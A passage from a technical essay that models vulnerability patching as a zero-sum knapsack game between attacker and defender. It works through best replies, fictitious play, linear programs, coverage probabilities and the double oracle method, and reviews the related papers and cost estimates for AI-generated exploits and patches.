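$$\sum_i (b_i z_i + m_i n_i)\le W_d,\qquad 0\le n_i\le N_i z_i,\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\},$$

with each $n_i$ a whole number. The middle condition keeps $n_i$ at zero unless the defender has paid for the preparation. Dynamic programming still works, but for each patch it now has to compare every possible number of machines, where before it compared only taking an item with leaving it.

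Exploits have the same kind of cost, with an even larger fixed part. In the 2024 paper, Goohs and colleagues give them a tooling cost and a scaling cost, but the formula, $B_i+M_i$, omits the number of machines, presumably by mistake. Once an attacker has a working exploit, using it on another machine or another organization costs little.

AI has also made patches cheaper, at least to draft. If OpenAI's $1,279 includes the patches, as its summary suggests, subtracting the $359 leaves $920 for finding the vulnerability, validating it and drafting the patch, so the draft alone cost less than that.

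A patch drafted by a model may not fix the vulnerability, however. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the software behaved, and few patches passed. Many closed only some of the routes, or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the underlying fault. Stronger models have come out since, and six hard cases are weak evidence about routine ones. But people still did much of the checking in OpenAI's own programme for open-source software that summer. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits manually reviewed every finding before passing it on, because the models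 also produced many false alarms.

All of this concerns writing patches, but the defender in the game only installs them. Cheap drafts give the defender more patches to install. If the drafts are unreliable, each patch also needs more testing, which raises $b$.

### Does an exploit still cost more than a patch?

Goohs and colleagues assume that an exploit costs ten to a hundred times as much as applying a patch. Their simulation, however, draws the cost parameters independently and uniformly from a range, so an exploit may well cost less than the matching patch.

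Dropping the ratio does no harm in itself, since only the proportions within each side's own costs and budget matter. Assuming independence is more of a problem, because the cost of exploiting a vulnerability may be linked to the cost of patching it. A kernel flaw, for instance, might be hard to exploit and also awkward to patch, since installing the patch usually means restarting the machine.

The ratio now looks doubtful as a description of real costs. If an exploit costs $321, a patch would have to cost between about $3 and $32 for the ratio to hold. If staff time costs $60 an hour, that allows between 3 and 32 minutes per patch. This is believable for installing a tested patch on one more machine, but much less so for preparation, because a single eight-hour day of testing costs $480, more than the exploit. So the assumption may hold for $m$, but $b$ can easily exceed the cost of an exploit.

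This comparison isn't entirely fair to the assumption, since it sets API charges for a successful local exploit against a made-up wage and a made-up day of testing. A complete attack costs more, but the direction of change is clear enough. The game depends on how many exploits the attack budget can buy, so halving every exploit cost has the same effect as doubling that budget.

### The two budgets

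The attack budget is the input with the least evidence. Attackers don't publish their accounts, and what they spend gives only a lower bound on what they could spend. A planner can at least convert a guessed budget into a number of exploits. An attacker with $10,000 could afford 27 at $359 each, or 7 at $1,279 each.

Money may not be the binding limit either. The attacker in the simulations of Jiang and colleagues has no fixed budget and develops whatever set of exploits brings in the most after costs. In some of their experiments, the attacker is also limited by capacity and can finish only one exploit per period. Because exploits can be reused, the attacker's budget is even harder to set in a game with one defender. An attacker who spends $10,000 on exploits for software that 200 organizations run can use the whole collection against each of them, not just $50 worth, though the attacker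 will have chosen it with all 200 in mind.

The patch budget is easier to set because the defender can count its own staff hours, but it depends on how long a round lasts. Two people working eight-hour days have 48 hours between them in a three-day round. If each patch takes eight hours to prepare, they can prepare at most six, with no time left to install them.

Outside evidence on patching mostly measures delay or backlog, not budgets. Anthropic said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities its Mythos Preview model had found were still unpatched, but that is partly because the model had found them so recently. By June 2026, OpenAI's programme had identified hundreds of security issues in 19 projects and merged dozens of patches. Jiang and colleagues had to assume a capacity for their simulated defenders, who each period repair 5% of the remaining affected machines as routine and have a budget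 to repair a further 5% of the original total.

Shehada and Qian measured the delay for Android and found that the Linux fixes for the vulnerabilities they had exploited took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones. That median covers only the eight combinations of vulnerability and phone that got a fix during the study, so the typical delay is probably longer. When Shehada and Qian included fixes that hadn't arrived, the median for Google's shared Android kernel, which gets fixes before the phones do, rose from 21.5 days to at least 71.4.

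For most of those 181 days, the phone's owner had nothing to install, however much staff time was available. A planner can represent this by setting the vulnerability's patch cost above the total patch budget. But the planner has to know about the vulnerability first, and only 3 of the 17 that the agents exploited appeared in Android's security bulletins.

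## Finding the best reply, and why repeating it goes in circles

A defender who knows how the attacker will behave faces an ordinary knapsack problem. This is the case in the 2022 patch-planning model of Goohs and colleagues, where the attacker picks targets in proportion to public hazard scores, regardless of what the defender patches.

Goohs and colleagues compared the best patch plan in this model with patching at random. They generated networks of 400 machines and 600 vulnerabilities, with hazard scores between 6 and 100 and patch costs between 10 and 100 per machine, and set the fixed preparation cost to zero. They tried 200 budgets, with 40 random networks for each. The optimized plan removed more hazard than the random one, and its advantage was greatest when the budget was small. This result was almost guaranteed, because the plan maximises total hazard removed, which was also the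 main measure in the comparison. The tests also assumed an attacker who never reacts.

If the values in the running example are the hazard scores, this defender patches {B,C} and loses 10 to an attacker who foresees it and exploits A. (One could argue that the scores should count twice, once for how often the attacker picks a vulnerability and once for the damage. The weights are then 100, 36 and 25, the defender patches A, and an attacker who foresees this gains 11 from B and C.)

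### The best reply is a knapsack

The same method works against any opponent whose probabilities are known, including one who randomizes in a clever way. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the defender's mixed plan patches vulnerability $i$. An exploit plan $x$ then has the expected payoff

$$\sum_i \mu_i(1-p_i)\,x_i .$$

This is a knapsack objective in which each value has shrunk from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i(1-p_i)$. The exploit costs and the attack budget stay as they were. On the other side, let $q_i$ be the chance that the attacker exploits $i$. A patch plan $y$ has the expected loss

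$$\sum_i \mu_i q_i \;-\; \sum_i \mu_i q_i\,y_i ,$$

and the defender can affect only the second sum. The defender's best reply is therefore the solution of a knapsack problem with values $\mu_i q_i$.

A player needs only the $n$ coverage probabilities to find the best reply to a mixed plan, even if that plan spreads its probability over millions of plans. Because the values add up, it doesn't matter whether the defender tends to patch B and C together or separately. If B and C were two ways into the same machine, the attacker would also need to know how often the defender patches both, and finding the best reply would no longer be a simple knapsack problem. Dynamic programming still works when the values are fractional, since only the costs have to be whole numbers.

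The best reply never has to be random. The payoff of a mixture of plans is a weighted average of the plans' payoffs, so at least one of the plans does as well as the mixture.

For example, suppose the defender patches {A} with probability 0.7 and {B,C} with probability 0.3. The attacker's reweighted values are 3 for A, 4.2 for B and 3.5 for C. Exploiting {B,C} earns 7.7 and exploiting A earns 3, so {B,C} is the best reply. No exploit plan can earn more than 7.7 against this mix, so 7.7 is also the defender's worst-case loss. A defender can find the worst-case loss of any mixed plan this way, by solving the attacker's knapsack.

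Goohs and colleagues (2024) give four short algorithms for finding these replies, two for answering a definite plan and two for answering coverage probabilities. They solve the knapsacks with standard software for yes-or-no variables.

### Second-guessing in the example

If each side can compute the other's plan, each will want to reply to it, then reply to that reply, and so on. In the example, let both sides start with {B,C}, the most valuable set that fits within either side's budget. At every later step, each side plays the best reply to the other's previous plan.

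| Step | Exploit plan | Patch plan | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {B,C} | {B,C} | 0 |
| 2 | {A} | {B,C} | 10 |
| 3 | {A} | {A} | 0 |
| 4 | {B,C} | {A} | 11 |
| 5 | {B,C} | {B,C} | 0 |

At step 2 the attacker changes plans to avoid the patches, while the defender has no reason to change. At step 3 the defender changes its patches in response. At step 4 the attacker changes plans again to avoid the new patches, and at step 5 both sides are back to their starting plans. The process would settle only if it reached two plans that were best replies to each other, and the example has no such pair.

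A finite game has a finite number of pairs of plans, so some pair must eventually come up again. If both sides break ties by a fixed rule, each pair determines the next, so everything after the repeated pair repeats too.

Over the four steps, each side uses each of its two plans half the time. If the attacker mixes {A} and {B,C} with even odds, the expected payoff is 5.5 when the defender patches A and 5 when the defender patches B and C, so it is at least 5 either way. If the defender mixes its two plans evenly, its expected loss is at most 5.5. Both bounds are close to the value of the game, calculated in the next section, which is 110/21, or about 5.24.

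They come close because 10 and 11 are nearly equal. If A were worth 100 instead of 10, the best replies would be the same at every step, and so would the cycle and the even mix. But a defender who patches A only half the time would then lose 50 on average to an attacker who exploits it, while the value of this game is about 9.9. A best reply depends on which plan is better, not by how much, so the frequencies in the cycle don't change with the stakes.

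### The 2024 simulation

Goohs and colleagues ran the same kind of sequence on randomly generated networks of 100 machines and 70 vulnerabilities. Hazard scores ranged from 6 to 100 and exploit costs from 100 to 700. The paper omits one end of the range for patch costs, but *Toward Formal Verification of Resource-Constrained Cyber Strategies* (Goohs and Pease, 2026) gives the full range as 0 to 100. Each side had a budget of 800, enough for two exploits or sixteen patches at average cost.

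Starting from random plans, the sequence usually entered a cycle within a few steps. Goohs and colleagues looked at dozens of networks but say they had not yet done wide statistical sampling. For one network, they published the payoff of every exploit plan in the sequence against every patch plan in it. In the table below, E0 and P0 are the random starting plans, and the other plans are numbered in the order of the steps. Plans with identical payoffs share a row or column.

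| | P0 | P1 | P2, P3 | P4, P5 | P6 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E0** | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| **E1** | 46 | 46 | 40 | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| **E2** | 50 | 46 | 40 | 47 | 41 | 40 |
| **E3, E4** | 46 | 43 | 43 | 40 | 43 | 40 |
| **E5, E6** | 49 | 46 | 40 | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| **Highest** | 50 | 46 | 43 | 47 | 43 | |

Each payoff is the number of machines captured. Every exploit plan except E0 earns at least 40 against these patch plans, and P2, P3 and P6 each lose at most 43 to these exploit plans. Goohs and colleagues conclude that the value of the game lies between 40 and 43 and that both sides can find plans within 7.5% of it.

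They stop short of solving the table, but it takes only a few lines. E2 does at least as well as E0, E1, E5 and E6 in every column. Once those rows are gone, P2 is at least as good for the defender as P0, P1 and P6. What remains is

| | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|
| **E2** | 40 | 47 |
| **E3** | 43 | 40 |

If the attacker uses E2 with probability $a$, the expected payoff is $43-3a$ against P2 and $40+7a$ against P4. Both payoffs equal 42.1 when $a=0.3$. The defender can hold the attacker to 42.1 by using P2 70% of the time and P4 30% of the time. Within the table, the best definite exploit plan guarantees the attacker 5% less than this value, and the best definite patch plan limits the attacker to about 2% more than it.

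Neither 40 nor 43 is a proven bound for the full game. A guarantee has to hold against every plan within the other side's budget, and the table tests each plan against only seven. Those seven would be enough if they always included the best reply. E3 was computed as the best reply to P2, P4 as the best reply to E3, and so on, but the computed replies aren't always the best. E5, the computed reply to P4, earns 46 against it, while E2 earns 47.

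The likely cause is the overlap problem described earlier, since the table counts each captured machine once while the knapsack adds up a value for every vulnerability. A patch plan outside the table might hold the attacker below 40, or an exploit plan outside it might earn more than 43 against P2, so the value of the full game could be higher or lower than the table's value of 42.1.

Goohs and colleagues also conclude that second-guessing is "not game changing". That seems fair for this table, where the payoff stays between 40 and 50 whatever either side does once the attacker stops choosing at random. In the running example, however, the payoff swings between 0 and 11. A defender who guesses right there can block everything the attacker does, which the simulated defender apparently can't do. One table and a few dozen networks are too little to show which case is more typical.

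### Two slips in the procedure

The paper's sequence starts with a mistake. Goohs and colleagues compute the attacker's first plan with every $y_i$ set to 1, as if the defender had patched everything. The reweighted values $\mu_i(1-y_i)$ are then all zero, so every exploit plan ties with doing nothing, and the solver could return any of them. They describe this step as a reply to random patching. If the defender is equally likely to patch each vulnerability, and that chance is less than 1, the reweighted values are proportional to $\mu_i$, so setting every $y_i$ to 0 gives the same plan. In the example, that plan is {B,C}, as in the first row of the cycle. The published E1 earns far more than the random plan, so the software may well have used the right numbers. For the defender's first step, it is correct to assume that the attacker exploits everything.

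Goohs and colleagues also misname their procedure by calling it fictitious play. In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1949, each player answers the *average* of everything the opponent has done so far. Goohs and Pease still use the name, and their 2026 slides describe each player as answering the opponent's prior strategy until the process converges to an approximate equilibrium. The example shows that this process need not converge.

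Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that modern textbooks have changed Brown's procedure too, though less. Brown's players take turns, so the second player's reply already takes into account the first player's latest move, while in most later work both players move at once. Both versions use the whole history, and the proof that the procedure finds the value of a zero-sum game applies to either one.

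The 2024 paper comes very close to Brown's procedure. Goohs and colleagues suggest recording how often each vulnerability appears in the cycle, then computing one more reply to those frequencies. That reply is a single plan rather than a mixed one, and the frequencies can be badly wrong, as they are when A is worth 100. To get fictitious play, a planner would update the frequencies after every step and compute a new reply to them each time, using the paper's two algorithms for coverage probabilities.

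### Answering the average

Here is Brown's turn-taking version applied to the example, starting with an attacker who exploits {B,C}. Each guarantee is the result a side can be sure of if it mixes its plans in the proportions it has used up to that step.

| Step | Exploit plan | Patch plan | Attacker gains at least | Defender loses at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {B,C} | {B,C} | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | {A} | {B,C} | 5 | 10 |
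| 3 | {A} | {A} | 3.67 | 6.67 |
| 4 | {A} | {A} | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| 5 | {B,C} | {A} | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 6 | {B,C} | {B,C} | 5 | 5.5 |
| 15 | {A} | {A} | 5.13 | 5.33 |
| 21 | {A} | {A} | 5.24 | 5.24 |

At step 4, for instance, the attacker has exploited {B,C} once and {A} three times. A defender who always patched A would have lost 11 over the four steps, and one who always patched B and C would have lost 30. Dividing the smaller total by four gives the attacker's guarantee, 2.75.

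After six steps both sides have used each of their plans three times, which gives the same 5 and 5.5 as the cycle. The procedure then keeps improving, and at step 21 both guarantees equal 110/21, so both mixes are exactly right. The defender faces a tie at that step, and I-then-II orderings matter; the table follows the rule of taking {A} first. Reaching the exact answer like this is luck and depends on the small whole numbers in the example.

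The guarantees hold no matter how early one stops. UCLA's *Approximating the Solution*, a set of lecture notes, lists this among the method's main advantages. The guarantees can get worse from one step to the next, as the attacker's does at step 3, so a planner should keep the best mix found so far for each side. In a large game, each step requires solving one knapsack problem for the attacker and one for the defender. The totals of those two knapsacks also give the guarantees, provided the solver finds the true optimum.

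Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the two guarantees always converge to the value of the game. The proof uses induction on the size of the payoff table and considers a long stretch of steps. If every plan on both sides was a best reply at some point in the stretch, the running totals can't be far apart, because one step changes a total by at most the largest payoff in the table. If some plan was never a best reply, play in that stretch was the same as in a smaller game without that plan, and the induction already limits how fast the gap can grow in that game. In both cases, the gap between the totals grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the gap per step shrinks to zero.

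The mixes themselves may never settle, though. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied games in which one player has a whole region of equilibrium strategies, all of which use every option. If that player starts outside the region, the average approaches the region but never converges to any one point in it, however the players break ties. A large patching game is unlikely to have equilibria that use every plan, so the theorem may not apply directly. But many different mixed plans can have the same coverage probabilities, so several equilibria are common. A planner should therefore use the gap between the guarantees to decide when to stop, not whether the mix has stopped changing.

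Brown's procedure computes a mixed plan, but it is a bad way to play an actual series of rounds. In a UCLA exercise, one player must play the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves, and the opponent knows it. In the patching example, an attacker who knows the defender follows this rule can predict each patch plan and exploit the unpatched set every time. In the long run, the rule makes the defender patch A in 11/21 of rounds and {B,C} in 10/21, so the attacker averages 220/21 per round, twice the value of the game.

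### How fast the gap closes

Robinson's proof gives only a very weak bound on the time needed. For a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the gap after $t$ steps is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With two plans on each side, the bound is $1/\sqrt t$, so cutting the gap to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many steps. With ten plans on each side, it could take $10^{18}$ times as many. The mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is $1/\sqrt t$ for games of every size.

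The first counterexample came from Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. Their payoff table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. It also describes a patching game with $n$ vulnerabilities of value 1 and equal costs, where the attacker's budget covers one exploit and the defender's covers all but one of the patches. The attacker earns 1 by choosing the unpatched vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The game has many ties, and if each is broken in the way that most slows convergence, the gap shrinks only at the rate $t^{-1/n}$.

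Breaking ties in a fixed order solves this problem. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, showed that Karlin's rate then holds for every table with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The result therefore also covers the game just described when its vulnerabilities have different values.

Even with a fixed order, the conjecture is false in general. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a ten-by-ten game with no ties after the first step in which the gap shrinks at the rate $t^{-1/3}$. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one undoes the progress made in the others. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) constructs, for every whole number $k \geq 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2-5$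 options per player and a rate of $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first step. At $k=4$, each player has 20 options, and cutting the gap to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps. The proof assistant Lean has checked the construction.

These games were constructed to be slow, and it remains unclear whether the payoffs of a patching game can produce the same delays without ties. Taking turns, as Brown's players did, seems to help in practice, as Robinson had already noticed in numerical examples, but it doesn't remove the worst cases. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) proves that when players take turns, a player's regret can still grow like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, which is again $1/\sqrt T$ per step. Regret is how much more the player would have gained by using the best single option throughout.

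A small change to the procedure gives a better guarantee. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest reply a weight of $1/t$ in the average. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) instead chooses the weight at each step to make the gap as small as possible, subject to a small minimum that keeps the process from getting stuck. The paper proves that the gap shrinks at a rate of $1/T$, multiplied by a constant that depends on the game. In its experiments on random games, the gap was roughly proportional to $n/T$, where $n$ is the number of options. This is less encouraging for patching games, where $n$ is the number of plans and can reach the trillions. Measuring the gap for each weight tried also requires solving two more knapsack problems.

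### Do public scores encourage second-guessing?

Goohs and colleagues predict that public scores such as CVSS may intensify second-guessing. They argue that a player who knows the other side's values, costs and budget can solve the other side's knapsack problem, and will then be tempted to choose a reply to that solution. In 2022, Goohs and colleagues made the related point that attackers can also use CVSS to choose which vulnerabilities to exploit against an organization that can't patch them all.

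This is correct as a description of the model, but the simulation offers no evidence that public scores make second-guessing *more* intense, because both sides have full information in every run. Testing that would require runs in which one side sees imprecise scores or none. Goohs and colleagues mention adding noise to the data as future work.

A public score is also much less dangerous if the defender doesn't turn it into a fixed rule. In the example, tossing a coin to choose between {A} and {B,C} cuts the worst expected loss from 10 to 5.5, even against an attacker who knows the scores and knows about the coin toss. Public patching rules, such as CISA's deadlines for federal agencies, probably reveal more than the scores do, because an attacker can work out from them which vulnerabilities an agency is likely to leave until later.

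In the published table, computing a plan instead of picking at random seems to matter more than second-guessing the opponent. The random exploit plan captures 29 machines, while every computed one captures at least 40. The random patch plan can lose 50, while the better computed plans lose at most 43. If attackers had no other way to judge vulnerabilities, public scores would help them mainly by letting them choose sensibly instead of at random. Real attackers can test software themselves, so the scores probably help them less than this.

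## Computing the equilibrium

Fictitious play took 21 steps to find the equilibrium of the running example, but two short equations give it directly. Larger games need a linear program, and usually a way to solve it without writing it out in full.

### The example by hand

With the dominated plans removed, each side chooses between {A} and {B,C}. Suppose the attacker exploits {A} with probability $a$ and {B,C} otherwise. The expected payoff is $11(1-a)$ if the defender patches A, and $10a$ if the defender patches B and C. The attacker chooses $a$ to make the smaller of these as large as possible. The two are equal at that point, so $a=\tfrac{11}{21}$ and the expected payoff is $\tfrac{110}{21}$, or about 5.24.

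If the defender patches {A} with probability $d$, exploiting A earns $10(1-d)$ and exploiting B and C earns $11d$. These are equal at $d=\tfrac{10}{21}$, where both are again $\tfrac{110}{21}$. The attacker can guarantee this expected payoff and the defender can prevent a higher one, so it is the value of the game.

To check the answer, let one side keep its mixed plan while the other tries each of its five plans in turn.

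| Plan | Attacker's gain from exploiting it | Defender's loss from patching it |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 10.48 |
| {A} | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| {B} | 2.86 | 7.62 |
| {C} | 2.38 | 8.10 |
| {B,C} | 5.24 | 5.24 |

Neither side can gain by switching. Every plan outside the two mixes does strictly worse, so the game has no other equilibrium. To play the mix, the defender can draw a random whole number from 1 to 21, patch A if it is 10 or less, and patch B and C otherwise.

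### The linear program over plans

With more than two useful plans per side, it is no longer clear which payoffs should be equal. A linear program works this out. Write $M(E,P)$ for the total value of the vulnerabilities that exploit plan $E$ contains and patch plan $P$ does not, and $\beta_P$ for the probability that the defender uses $P$. The defender solves

$$\min_{v,\,\beta}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_P \beta_P\, M(E,P) \le v \ \text{ for every exploit plan } E, \qquad \sum_P \beta_P = 1, \qquad \beta_P \ge 0.$$

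Each constraint limits the attacker's gain from one exploit plan to at most $v$, so the smallest possible $v$ is the defender's lowest worst-case loss. With only the two useful patch plans in the example, the constraints that matter are $10\,\beta_{BC}\le v$ and $11\,\beta_A\le v$, which use the same expressions as before.

The attacker's program maximises a guaranteed payoff $u$ over probabilities $\alpha_E$, subject to $\sum_E \alpha_E M(E,P)\ge u$ for every patch plan $P$. It is the dual of the defender's program, so their optimal values are equal, and standard software returns both solutions from a single run.

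The linear program can be too large to solve because it has a variable for every patch plan and a constraint for every exploit plan. A game with 50 equally costly vulnerabilities and a budget for 25 exploits would need 126 trillion constraints.

### Coverage probabilities

The payoff has a simpler structure than this program suggests. The two sides draw their plans independently, so with the coverage probabilities from the previous section, $q_i$ for exploits and $p_i$ for patches, the attacker gains $\mu_i$ with probability $q_i(1-p_i)$. The expected payoff is therefore

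$$\sum_i \mu_i\, q_i\,(1-p_i).$$

The expected payoff depends on the mixed plans only through $p$ and $q$. In the example, $q$ is $\tfrac{11}{21}$ for A and $\tfrac{10}{21}$ for B and C, while $p$ is $\tfrac{10}{21}$ for A and $\tfrac{11}{21}$ for B and C. The sum is $(10\cdot 121+6\cdot 100+5\cdot 100)/441$, which is $\tfrac{110}{21}$ again.

Each side can therefore choose $n$ coverage probabilities instead of a probability for every plan. Let $X$ be the set of exploit plans that fit the attack budget, each written as a list of zeros and ones, and let $Y$ be the same for patch plans. The coverage probabilities that mixed plans can produce form the convex hulls of these sets, meaning all weighted averages of their members. The value of the game is

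$$\max_{q\,\in\,\mathrm{conv}\,X}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{conv}\,Y}\ \sum_i \mu_i\, q_i\,(1-p_i).$$

A game like this is bilinear, meaning that the payoff is linear in $q$ when $p$ is fixed and linear in $p$ when $q$ is fixed. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) puts a wide range of security games into this form. The attacker in these games picks a single target, so only the defender's set of plans is complicated. *From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) handles games in which both sides have enormous numbers of plans. In its version of Colonel Blotto, the coverage probabilities are the chances of sending exactly $j$ soldiers to field $i$.

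### Coverage that no lottery can produce

The budget constraint alone cannot replace $\mathrm{conv}\,Y$. Every mixed plan has an average cost $\sum_i w_i^d p_i$ of at most $W_d$, but so do some coverage probabilities that no mixed plan can produce.

Suppose the defender in the example wants to always patch B and to patch A half the time. The average cost is $1+\tfrac12\cdot 2=2$, exactly the patch budget. But patching B leaves only 1 unit, and A costs 2, so a defender who always patches B can never patch A.

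A planner would also get this answer by minimising the worst-case loss subject only to the average budget. The attacker would earn $10\cdot\tfrac12=5$ by exploiting A, or 5 by exploiting B and C, all of it from C. The planner would therefore promise a loss of at most 5, but no real patching lottery can guarantee a loss below 5.24.

In the example, no plan within the budget combines A with B or C, so the correct limits are $p_A+p_B\le 1$ and $p_A+p_C\le 1$, with no probability below zero. A long list of vulnerabilities can require an enormous number of inequalities.

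The average budget still gives bounds if the planner loosens one side at a time. Loosening only the defender's budget can't raise the value of the game, so it gives a lower bound of 5. Loosening only the attacker's gives an upper bound of $\tfrac{44}{7}$, or about 6.29. (Loosening both gives the divisible game, whose value is neither an upper nor a lower bound.) These bounds depend on the game being zero-sum. In *Computing Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games*, Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso (2020) let players take fractions of items in two general-sum games, where payoffs need not cancel. One game gains an equilibrium and the other loses some, and they conclude that the relaxed game yields no bounds on the players' equilibrium payoffs.

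### Turning coverage into a lottery

Even when the coverage probabilities are valid, the defender has to draw a whole plan at random instead of randomizing over each vulnerability separately. With the equilibrium probabilities in the example, separate draws would select A together with B or C about 37% of the time, which would exceed the defender's budget.

Suppose the defender wants to patch A half the time, B half the time and C a quarter of the time. This target meets the limit $p_A+p_B\le 1$ exactly. The steps for finding a lottery are:

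1. Choose an affordable plan that meets exactly every limit that the target meets exactly. Here {A} will do.
2. Draw a line from that plan through the target, and follow it until it leaves the convex hull. Starting from {A}, or $(1,0,0)$, the line passes through $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and leaves at $(0,1,\tfrac12)$. The target is halfway between, so {A} gets probability $\tfrac12$.
3. Repeat from the exit point until it is itself a plan. The point $(0,1,\tfrac12)$ is halfway between {B,C} and {B}, so each of these gets probability $\tfrac14$.

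Each exit point meets at least one more limit exactly, which leaves fewer dimensions, so the procedure uses at most $n+1$ plans. Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver proved that an algorithm can find such a lottery quickly if it can quickly test points against the convex hull. Xu uses their theorem to show that the defender in a zero-sum security game never needs to mix more than $n+1$ plans.

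For knapsack games, Carvalho and colleagues reduce this bound to $n$. The plans a player mixes in equilibrium are all best replies, so they lie on a face of the convex hull with at most $n-1$ dimensions. Any point on such a face is a mixture of at most $n$ plans. Their result covers general-sum games with any number of players. In their model, each player earns a value for each item chosen, plus a bonus or penalty if another player chooses it too. Dueling Knapsack fits this model if the attacker earns $\mu_i$ for an exploit and loses the same amount when the defender patches it, and the defender earns only the value saved. With 50 vulnerabilities, each side then needs to mix at most 50 plans, out of possibly trillions.

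### The double oracle method

The difficulty is finding out which plans those are. The double oracle method starts with a few plans and adds others only when one side would gain by using them. (An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best reply.)

1. Choose at least one starting plan for each side.
2. Solve the small game in which both sides may use only the plans collected so far. This is the linear program above, with few variables and few constraints.
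3. Find each side's best reply to the other's mixed plan, looking at all plans that fit the budget. This takes one knapsack problem per side, with the reweighted values from the previous section.
4. Stop if neither reply does better than the value of the small game. Otherwise add the replies that do, and return to step 2.

As in fictitious play, the best replies also show what each side's mixed plan guarantees, and these two guarantees are lower and upper bounds on the value of the full game. Here is the method applied to the example, with both sides starting from {B,C}.

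| Round | Exploit plans | Patch plans | Value of the small game | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {B,C} | {B,C} | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | {A}, {B,C} | {B,C} | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | {A}, {B,C} | {A}, {B,C} | 5.24 | 5.24 | 5.24 |

In round 1 the defender already has its best reply to {B,C}, but the attacker could gain 10 by exploiting A, so {A} is added to the exploit plans. In round 2 the attacker uses only {A}, and the defender would do better by patching A. In round 3 the attacker's reweighted values are $\tfrac{110}{21}$ for A, $\tfrac{60}{21}$ for B and $\tfrac{50}{21}$ for C. The best total within the attack budget is $\tfrac{110}{21}$, so no new exploit plan helps the attacker. No new patch plan helps the defender either, so the bounds are equal.

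The small game's value jumps from 0 to 10 before settling, so it is not by itself a bound on the full game's value. The table published by Goohs and colleagues is a small game of this kind. A double oracle run could start from the table's two mixed strategies, find each side's exact best reply among all plans within the budget, and continue until the bounds for the full game meet.

A planner who uses the greedy method in step 3 may still find useful new plans, but the upper bound is no longer guaranteed, because it can be too low if the method misses the attacker's best reply. Optimization software that stops early usually reports a proven limit on how good the best plan could be, and the planner can use that limit instead.

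The method always finishes, because every round before the last adds at least one new plan and there are finitely many plans. In Daskalakis and Pan's game of one exploit against $n-1$ patches, the equilibrium uses $n$ plans on each side, so the method needs at least $n$ rounds if it starts with one plan each. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the method can need exponentially many rounds in some games with several moves. For one of their two classes of games, partially observable stochastic games, this holds however the method breaks ties. In Dueling Knapsack each player moves only once, so these results don't establish how many rounds the method can need there.

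*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) provides the nearest practical evidence. One player, Blue, chooses a route through a road network while the other, Red, chooses which road segments to attack within a budget. The game is zero-sum and the penalties add up, so Red's best reply is a knapsack problem with reweighted values. Blue's best reply is a shortest path. The paper's printed formula for Red's values also includes Blue's ordinary travel time, which Red can't affect, so anyone adapting the method should leave it out.

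On a map of eastern Ukraine with 18,110 road segments, the method took 19 rounds and 1.24 seconds when Red's budget was 1, and 49 rounds and 2.67 seconds when it was 6. Each run stopped when the bounds were within 0.1 of each other. Against a budget of 6, a vehicle that always took the fastest route would get through 8% of the time, compared with 71% for the computed mix of routes. Red's budgets were very small, though, and Blue had no budget. A patching game with large budgets on both sides could take many more rounds.

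### How hard the game is

If the patch budget is zero and every patch costs something, the defender can't patch anything, and the value of the game is the largest total value that fits the attack budget. Finding that total is an ordinary knapsack problem, so finding the value of Dueling Knapsack is NP-hard. When the attack budget covers every exploit, the defender faces a knapsack problem in the original values. Černý and colleagues prove that their game is NP-hard in the same way, using a network with only one route.

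The game remains hard to solve even when the attacker can afford only one exploit and can find its best reply by checking each vulnerability in turn. If each vulnerability $i$ has value $\mu_i=1/(1-p_i)$ for some chosen probability $p_i$ below 1, the defender can hold the loss to 1 or less exactly when some patching lottery covers every $i$ with probability at least $p_i$. A fast algorithm for such games would therefore also provide a fast test of which coverage probabilities are possible. By another theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, such a test would give a fast algorithm for the knapsack problem. Xu proved more generally that, for zero-sum security games, the equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the defender's best reply can.

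In the other direction, a planner who can solve knapsack problems can solve the whole game with a manageable number of them. Written in coverage probabilities, the defender's problem is

$$\min_{v,\;p\,\in\,\mathrm{conv}\,Y}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \mu_i(1-p_i)\,x_i \le v \ \text{ for every exploit plan } x \in X.$$

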